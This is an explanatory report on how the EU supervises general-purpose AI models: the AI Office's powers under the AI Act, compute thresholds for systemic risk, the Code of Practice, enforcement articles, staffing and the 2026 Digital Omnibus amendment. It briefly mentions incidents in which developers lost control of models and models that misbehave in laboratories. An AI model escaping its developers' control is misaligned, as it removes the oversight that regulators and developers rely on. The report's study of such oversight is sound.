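# Who oversees general-purpose AI models in the European Union: the AI Office, other authorities and cybersecurity law

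## The bodies and laws involved

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, meaning models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 that can write, translate, program and do many other tasks. The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, gives the Commission this authority, which it exercises through a part of its staff called the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies and compel them to hand over information.

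Other authorities have related powers. Companies put AI models into products, banks and utilities come to depend on them, models process personal data, and attackers can use them to break into networks. National product inspectors, data protection authorities, financial supervisors and cybersecurity bodies each deal with some part of this, mostly under laws whose drafters did not have AI models in mind.

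### Models and systems

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained core, a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the application that a company builds around the model. ChatGPT is a system with a website, user accounts and filters, and a model such as GPT-5 produces its answers. Jugel's AI Office slides, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, also use ChatGPT as an example.

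OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot, so it is the "provider" of each. The Act uses that word for whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If a recruitment firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is a "downstream provider" under the definitions in *Article 3*, a copy of the amended text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The firm answers to a national authority for its ranking tool, while OpenAI answers to the Commission for the model.

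A firm that retrains someone else's model can become a model provider itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for this at one third of the computation used to train the original.

### The systemic-risk class

The Act defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different applications. Because this definition gives developers little to measure, the guidelines add a threshold for training compute, the number of floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications) used to train the model. A model that exceeds 10^23 operations and generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. A model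 that exceeds the threshold but does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather, does not count.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words in the training data). Training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same data takes about 10^25 operations, which is the threshold for the Act's stricter rules.

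The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a model belongs to the systemic-risk class. A systemic risk is one that is specific to those capabilities and could spread widely and seriously harm health, safety, security, rights or society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers in the class must assess and reduce these risks, in addition to completing the paperwork required of every general-purpose provider.

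A model can also enter the class without passing the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's official consolidated text of *Article 51*, the Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers. An annex lists the factors the Commission should weigh, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

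Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. It is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can get more capability out of the same computation. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when progress in algorithms or hardware makes that necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

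A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. The provider may then try to rebut the presumption, for instance with benchmark results, but its duties stay in force while the Commission considers the case.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. This limit will matter for models that misbehave inside a laboratory. It is in tension with the 2025 guidelines, which date a provider's duties from the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data.

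### Who can bind a company and who can only advise

Under the AI Act, only the AI Office can bind the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 3 defines the Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, so its acts are legally the Commission's. Its powers range from requesting information to imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, although the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the tool it uses first. Only a few dozen people would examine a frontier model. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models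 at 36.

Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state sends one representative to the AI Board, and the AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. The Board advises and cannot give orders to companies, but the Commission must consult it before evaluating a model. In August 2025 the Commission and the Board confirmed that the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

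The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026 for two-year terms. Its one formal instrument is the qualified alert, which a simple majority of members can send to the AI Office when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel has no power over companies. A third of its members can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

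National market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* sets out their powers to obtain documentation, datasets and source code, require companies to make corrections, and impose penalties. Their remit covers systems such as the recruitment tool, but not models such as GPT-5. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised some systems, mainly those from the same provider as the underlying model.

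Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these national authorities, but many were slow to do so. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Their choices also vary. Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Luxembourg's intended one is its data protection authority, and Ireland had spread the work over about 15 authorities by September 2025, Euronews (2025) reported. Denmark still had no designated supervisor four days after enforcement began, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Whether a company facing a complaint deals with an experienced regulator, or any regulator, could therefore depend on the country.

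ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, is based in Greece. It publishes guidance, helps member states coordinate and runs shared services such as the European vulnerability database, but it cannot give companies orders or fine them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ENISA also has a permanent seat on the advisory forum, a group of outside stakeholders that advises the Commission and the AI Board.

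Every member state also has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. These teams receive reports of cyberattacks, warn others and help victims recover. The national cybersecurity authority, rather than the CSIRT, issues orders and fines, though in some countries the CSIRT is part of that authority.

Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves fully in force. They can order a company to stop processing personal data and can impose large fines, whether the data passes through a model, a chatbot or an ordinary database. A model provider can therefore face a binding order from a national authority that has no role in supervising models under the AI Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and is also their market surveillance authority for AI systems.

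Financial supervisors can give binding orders to the banks, insurers and investment firms they oversee, including on how those firms manage the technology they buy. National authorities do most of this supervision. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, oversee technology suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. They can inspect these suppliers and demand information from them, but can only make recommendations about their security.

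### Five laws and what each attaches to

The AI Act applies to AI models and systems. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to products, and requires manufacturers of hardware or software for the EU market to design it securely and deal with its flaws throughout its life. NIS2, a directive on network security, applies to organisations. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the 18 sectors it covers, from energy, health and banking to food production and postal services. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes more detailed duties of the same kind on financial firms. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 mainly gives ENISA a permanent mandate and creates a framework for EU security certificates, which companies mostly seek voluntarily.

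NIS2 is the only directive of the five, so it works through national laws that each member state has to pass. In July 2026 the Commission was still calling on governments to put its rules into effect urgently.

| Law | What it regulates | Who enforces it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | AI models and AI systems | AI Office for general-purpose models and some systems; national market surveillance authorities for other systems | In force 1 August 2024; model duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
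| CRA (Regulation 2024/2847) | Hardware and software products | National market surveillance authorities | In force 10 December 2024; reporting duties from 11 September 2026; full application 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) | Important organisations in 18 sectors | National cybersecurity authorities | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Financial supervisors; three European authorities for critical suppliers | 17 January 2025 |
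| Cybersecurity Act (Regulation 2019/881) | ENISA and security certification | National certification authorities for certificates | In force 27 June 2019 |

### Why AI law and cybersecurity law met

For a time, cybersecurity law and the AI Act could be applied largely separately. Cybersecurity law requires manufacturers to fix flaws in their products and operators to protect their networks, whatever tools an attacker uses. The AI Act places duties on the providers of one such tool, AI models. Both laws are relevant to a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The AI Office regards this ability as a systemic risk that the provider must reduce. For a hospital or a software company, it means more attacks and less time to repair each flaw. The hospital's security staff would also like to use such a model, because it can help them find flaws before an intruder does.

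The European Commission's July 2026 plan addressed AI and cybersecurity together. It cited research from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which suggests that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete unaided doubles within months. The Commission also argued that AI now finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, giving attackers the advantage. The developers of the strongest models are mostly outside the EU, and they decide which defenders may use these models, often without publishing their criteria.

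The regulator of AI models therefore needs staff who understand hacking, while a cybersecurity agency needs access to models it has no authority over. Under the plan, the Commission and ENISA are to work together, and the group in which member states coordinate NIS2 is asked to cooperate with the AI Board where appropriate. The plan is a non-binding policy paper, so it does not change any authority's legal powers.

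### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **17 October 2024:** The deadline for national NIS2 laws passes.
- **10 December 2024:** The CRA enters into force, with most duties postponed.
- **17 January 2025:** DORA begins to apply.
- **2 February 2025:** The AI Act's first prohibitions take effect.
- **2 August 2025:** Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models. Member states reach their deadline for naming AI authorities.
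- **1 June 2026:** The Commission appoints the scientific panel.
- **7 July 2026:** The Commission adopts its plan on cybersecurity and AI.
- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, enters into force.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers.
- **11 September 2026:** Manufacturers must start reporting actively exploited flaws and severe incidents under the CRA.
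- **2 December 2026:** A ban begins on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

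## The AI Act's rules for models and the Commission's sole power to enforce them

Chapter V of the AI Act sets out model providers' duties, mainly in Article 53 for all general-purpose models and Article 55 for those with systemic risk.

### Duties of every provider

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model, keep that documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. The recruitment firm with the applicant-ranking tool, for example, needs to know what the model can and cannot do before it can meet its own duties under the Act. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when a rights holder has opted out of data mining, and must publish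 a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. Authorities must keep any trade secrets in the documents they receive confidential.

A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (its trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use need not prepare either set of documentation. It must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. The exception does not apply to models in the systemic-risk class.

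### Additional duties for systemic-risk models

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds four duties for providers in the systemic-risk class. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadlines in days. They must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters, so one theft could undo the other precautions.

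These duties leave much of the judgement to the provider. The company that wants to sell the model also chooses and runs the tests and decides which safeguards are enough. The Commission mainly checks that work.

### Which models the rules cover

The duties apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a product of its own. OpenAI would therefore have these duties even if it offered only ChatGPT and never sold access to the model behind it. A model that a company uses purely internally is exempt only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model is not in the systemic-risk class.

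It is less clear whether Chapter V applies to a provider that sells a model only outside the EU when another company brings the model to Europe inside a product. The Future of Life Institute argues in its guide to enforcement that it would still apply, but acknowledges that this remains to be confirmed in practice.

Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission explains in its answers to frequent questions. The delay covers GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but not GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are all newer than GPT-5, so the delay does little to limit the Commission's power over them.

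### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not list tests or set an acceptable level of risk. The Code of Practice, drafted with help from developers and outside experts, supplies much of this detail. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework explaining how they will assess risks and when they will accept them. They also give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it. The chapter contains numbered measures and appendices on particular problems. For AI agents, which act on their own to carry out tasks, the Commission refers providers to the entries on autonomy and tool use.

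By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also lists Amazon and Mistral AI, and identifies Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories when enforcement began, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. That code concerns the Act's transparency rules, not the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

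Providers that sign the Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet their duties, which are the same whether or not they sign. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption. A provider that neither follows a standard nor adheres to the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses for adequacy.

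The practical benefits of signing come mostly from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The Commission promises signatories more trust and says it will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

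To fine a company that breaks the Code, the Commission would have to find that the company had also infringed the Act. However, a company that had relied on the Code to prove compliance would no longer have that proof.

### The enforcement steps, article by article

activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 88* gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The articles that follow run from monitoring to market bans, with fines in a separate chapter. The AI Board has to be consulted at only one step.

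| Article | What happens | Role of the AI Board |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers and receives complaints from downstream providers | None |
| 90 | The scientific panel sends a qualified alert | The Commission informs it before acting on the alert |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | The AI Office informs it |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The AI Office must consult it first |
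| 93 | The Commission requests corrective measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The AI Office informs it |
| 101 | The Commission imposes a fine | The Commission informs it "as appropriate" |

**Monitoring and complaints (Article 89).** The AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They are well placed to do so because they work with the model and hold the documentation its provider had to give them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints in any official EU language but requires complainants to identify themselves. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small firm may still hesitate to report a supplier it cannot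 easily replace. People who work with model providers can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

A qualified alert under Article 90 needs votes from at least 31 of the scientific panel's 60 members. It must identify a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The process can take longer if the Office asks the panel for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers.

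The panel's independence has practical limits under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. But the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and members are paid only for tasks the Office requests. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but without pay.

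**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not need a complaint or an alert first. *Article 91* requires each request to give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

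Opinions differ on how often the Commission should use this power. The Commission has held informal technical dialogues since 2025 and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fall short. Christoph describes a more active approach, in which the AI Office would ask every signatory to show how it is keeping its commitments. This would reveal gaps early and make such requests routine. If the Office instead waited for something to go wrong, companies would learn to expect action only afterwards. In July 2026, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

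Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the information it has received is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Board cannot veto an evaluation.

**Corrective measures (Article 93).** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider meet its duties under Article 53, or under Article 54, which requires most non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office must consult the Board before it conducts that evaluation. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

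Article 93 sets no similar condition for the harshest measures. The Commission may restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could remove a model from the market without evaluating it. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate.

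These measures work best on models that run on the provider's own computers, because the provider can switch off access for European customers within hours but cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, which The Next Web gives as an example of a powerful open-weight model, would pose this problem.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk. If it does so during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. He warns that if the Commission accepts vague assurances, other providers will conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

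**Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum in every case at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum of 1% that he gives for withholding information or access.

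When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under the Code. Before imposing the fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How a national authority can involve the Commission

Suppose a national market surveillance authority finds that the recruitment firm's tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and suspects the underlying model is the cause. The authority can order the firm to correct its tool. It can also ask the model's provider for technical documentation. The provider has a duty to cooperate, but if it refuses, the authority cannot enforce Chapter V.

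The Act gives the authority two ways to involve the Commission. If the tool is a high-risk system and the authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must supply that information under Article 75(3). Under Article 88(2), the authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the provider, where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's work. Article 88 does not oblige the Commission to agree.

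Members of the public might be able to use the same route. Article 85 lets any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The Future of Life Institute argues that such complaints could cover models as well as systems, since the article does not exclude models. The authority could then take the matter to the Commission. This interpretation is plausible but untested, and the article's reference to the "relevant" authority may support a narrower reading.

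### The case for a single enforcer

*Recital 162*, in the Act's preamble, explains the Commission's sole power to enforce these rules by referring to "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". Few people can test a frontier model, and a provider usually sells the same model in every member state. If 27 authorities each examined it, they would compete for the same specialists and might reach different conclusions.

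Europe's experience with data protection supports this argument. Marcelin describes how national authorities have to cooperate on cross-border GDPR cases. Christoph argues that dividing the work this way has slowed enforcement, and points to criticism that some authorities lack resources and apply the law inconsistently. Member states have been slow to appoint national AI authorities, which suggests that having those authorities enforce the AI Act's rules for models could have caused similar problems.

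The Commission also has experience of supervising large technology companies under the Digital Services Act, whose rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but they persuaded platforms to take the rules more seriously. He adds that the team handling the cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

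### The objection that the Commission is a political body

Besides enforcing the law, the Commission proposes legislation, negotiates trade agreements and runs industrial policy. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of government, but the AI Office is part of the Commission's staff. The Office must also promote AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation and health alongside those for safety and compliance, and describes work to increase the use of AI across Europe.

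Most of the strongest models come from American companies, and McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that earlier EU fines on American technology firms had annoyed President Trump. The Commission might therefore delay a justified fine to protect a trade negotiation. It also wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology, so an American company could suspect that a fine was meant to help European industry.

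The provider's right to a hearing and the Court's power to review fines offer some protection against excessive enforcement, but they are much less useful when the Commission decides not to act. The scientific panel can then send an alert, and national authorities and downstream providers can press for action, but none of them can make the Commission open a case. The Commission has taken too few decisions on AI models for anyone to judge how much politics affects them.

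### The objection that the staff is too small

Governments raised this concern before the AI Office existed. In February 2024, Euronews reported that Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries asking how the EU would pay for the Office and seeking assurances about its staffing. The Commission expected to need about 100 people. Later counts differ partly because they cover different parts of the Office. The most useful count, in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, covers the two units that do most of the enforcement.

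| Date | Staff | Who the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 100 | Whole AI Office | Euronews |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole AI Office | Transformer |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole AI Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| About June 2026 | More than 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates advanced models | The Next Web |
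| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Safety unit and compliance unit together | Politis |

The figure of more than 140 staff comes from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It covers all six units, several of which do not enforce anything, while reports of a 36-person team refer only to the safety unit. Virkkunen put that unit at more than 40. Departures or different ways of counting temporary staff might explain the small difference, but neither source includes an explanation.

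McNeil reported on 31 July 2026 that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis, carrying a Cyprus News Agency report, said about 40 posts would become available in the safety and compliance units during 2027. If both refer to the same recruitment, most of these people were not yet in place when enforcement began.

Even the combined figure of 71 is well below what outsiders have recommended. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, although it has no law to enforce.

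Pay is only part of the AI Office's recruitment problem. Transformer found that the Office was advertising salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Hiring also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The Office hired EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities, whereas the British institute could recruit from most countries for many technical jobs. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as adviser.

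In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing as fast as its tasks. If the Commission fills all the posts expected in 2027 and nobody leaves, the safety and compliance units will have about 110 people, a little over half the number Voss wanted.

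## The 2026 amendment that moved some AI systems to the AI Office

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained enforcement powers over models and took sole charge of some AI systems, including ChatGPT. Its authority over systems came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that mostly postpones or simplifies companies' duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the amendment's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and its date of entry into force as 27 July. The Office's authority over systems began six days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

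### The original division

Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission supervised models and national authorities supervised most systems, so a company's model and the chatbot it built on that model could have different supervisors. If the chatbot gave teenagers harmful advice, the cause might be the model's training or a weak filter in the chatbot. The Commission could order changes to the model and a national authority could order changes to the filter, but neither had clear authority over the whole product.

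The division was never complete, because the original Article 75 let the AI Office monitor and supervise an AI system if its provider had also developed the underlying model. This power was not exclusive, so a national authority could claim jurisdiction over the same system.

Governments also disagreed about which systems the old article covered. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of remarks from 21 member states, Austria argued that the article left out every high-risk system. "High-risk" is the Act's term for systems with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, that are subject to the strictest duties. Austria reasoned that a system is high-risk because of a specific purpose, while the Office's role was limited to systems with many purposes.

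### What Article 75 now covers

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, uses these terms for services that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

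In EU competition law, an "undertaking" is a single economic unit, even if it contains several legal entities. If the word has that meaning here, a developer cannot avoid the AI Office's oversight by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, a risk Poland had raised. Czechia and Italy complained that the word was unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead, but the final text kept "undertaking".

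Article 75 has four exceptions. National authorities supervise these systems instead, as the Slovenian regulator explains in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

| Exception | Examples |
|---|---|
| Systems related to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | Software in a medical device, toy or lift |
| Systems in point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure | A safety component in an electricity grid |
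| Systems that the police, border agencies or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)" | A bank's own credit-scoring system |
| Systems in point 8 of Annex III, as regards the administration of justice | A tool that helps judges research the law |

Systems that EU institutions use or provide also stay with the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The third exception covers only systems that the police, border agencies and financial institutions provide themselves. If a model developer sells a police force a system built on the developer's own model, the AI Office supervises the developer, and a national authority supervises the police force as a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system in its work. The Office supervises deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same undertaking as its provider.

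The reference to Article 74(6) is puzzling, because that provision concerns financial institutions, while Article 74(8) deals with the police and border authorities. Read literally, the condition would mean that the exception covers almost no police systems. The legislators probably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, on the deal of 7 May 2026, lists law enforcement and border management as separate areas that stay with national authorities.

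The four exceptions apply only to the first group of systems. The AI Office supervises the provider of any system that is part of a very large platform, whatever the system does.

For now, the Office can enforce mainly the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules against these providers. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

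### How the text changed during negotiations

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), made an exception only for products under Annex I. In February 2026, the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, discussed a narrower version, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text left more systems with national authorities than either draft did.

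| Issue | Commission proposal | Council draft, February 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have developed both model and system | The same provider | The same provider or undertaking | The same provider or undertaking |
| Systems left to national authorities | Those related to Annex I products | Those, plus critical infrastructure | Those, plus systems from the police, border authorities and financial institutions, and systems for the courts |
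| Systems in very large platforms and search engines | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| Where the Office's detailed powers appear | In a later Commission act | Mostly in the AI Act | In the AI Act, apart from some procedural details |
| Who checks high-risk systems before sale, where the Act requires an outside check | The Commission, which may delegate | The Commission, which may delegate | Independent testing bodies, on the Commission's behalf |

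Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June.

Two of the changes in the table responded to objections from Estonia and Spain. Estonia had argued that EU legislators, not the Commission, must decide the essential limits of investigative powers and penalties. The final text sets these limits in the Act and leaves the Commission to settle matters such as access to case files. Spain had warned that the Commission would lose independence if it certified a high-risk system before sale and then policed it afterwards. The Commission must now hand the pre-sale check to outside testing bodies, although it can withdraw the task from one that performs badly.

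The Commission estimated that its new tasks, which include running a scheme for supervised testing of new systems, would need 53 full-time staff. It could move 15 from other work and would have to recruit the other 38. McNeil reported the same number of additional people in July 2026. If these are the same posts, the Commission planned them for its new work on systems, and they do little to ease the shortage of people examining models. The final text requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the normal EU budget procedure.

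The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment. It described its amendments as technical and saw no alternative policies worth comparing. Sweden disagreed when it commented on the Council's draft, saying that changes with such effects on national authorities would normally require a careful assessment.

### The case for central supervision

The AI Office already had sole authority over models, and to find out why a chatbot misbehaves, an investigator has to understand the model inside it. Specialists are scarce, which is one reason to have a single enforcer for models and therefore also a reason to have the same enforcer supervise these systems.

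A single supervisor also makes it harder for a company to blame a fault on a part of the product that the authority doesn't oversee. The European Commission added that if it enforced both the AI Act and the DSA, it could apply them coherently to a chatbot on a large platform. It also expected member states to save money because they would no longer have to supervise these systems.

Some governments supported the change despite doubts about the wider plan. Germany backed central supervision of AI on very large platforms. It also wanted the AI Office to oversee other systems from providers of systemic-risk models, except those under Annex I. It accepted that the change could ease the burden on national authorities. Poland recognised the technical and organisational advantages, and Spain did not object to the division of responsibilities.

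### The case for national supervision

Germany objected mainly that the new rule depends on who developed the model, not on how risky the system is. Suppose two companies sell identical tools for ranking job applicants. One trained its own general-purpose model, and the other pays for access to someone else's. The AI Office supervises the first company and a national authority supervises the second, even though an unfair rejection by either tool does the applicant the same harm. The final text does not resolve this problem.

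Several governments doubted that the AI Office would know enough about the fields in which companies use AI. The Netherlands raised this as a general concern, and Germany wanted to keep credit scoring and insurance with the financial authorities that already supervise those businesses. The Netherlands also expected the Office's responsibilities to grow as smaller organisations became able to develop general-purpose models.

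Austria objected that an authority with deep insight into the work of police forces, courts and migration services must be free from political influence, and that an EU body close to political functions could not be. The exceptions for the police, border authorities and courts address much of this concern. Austria also wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's prohibitions, arguing that some fundamental rights need protection however unlikely the harm. The final text did not include this suggestion.

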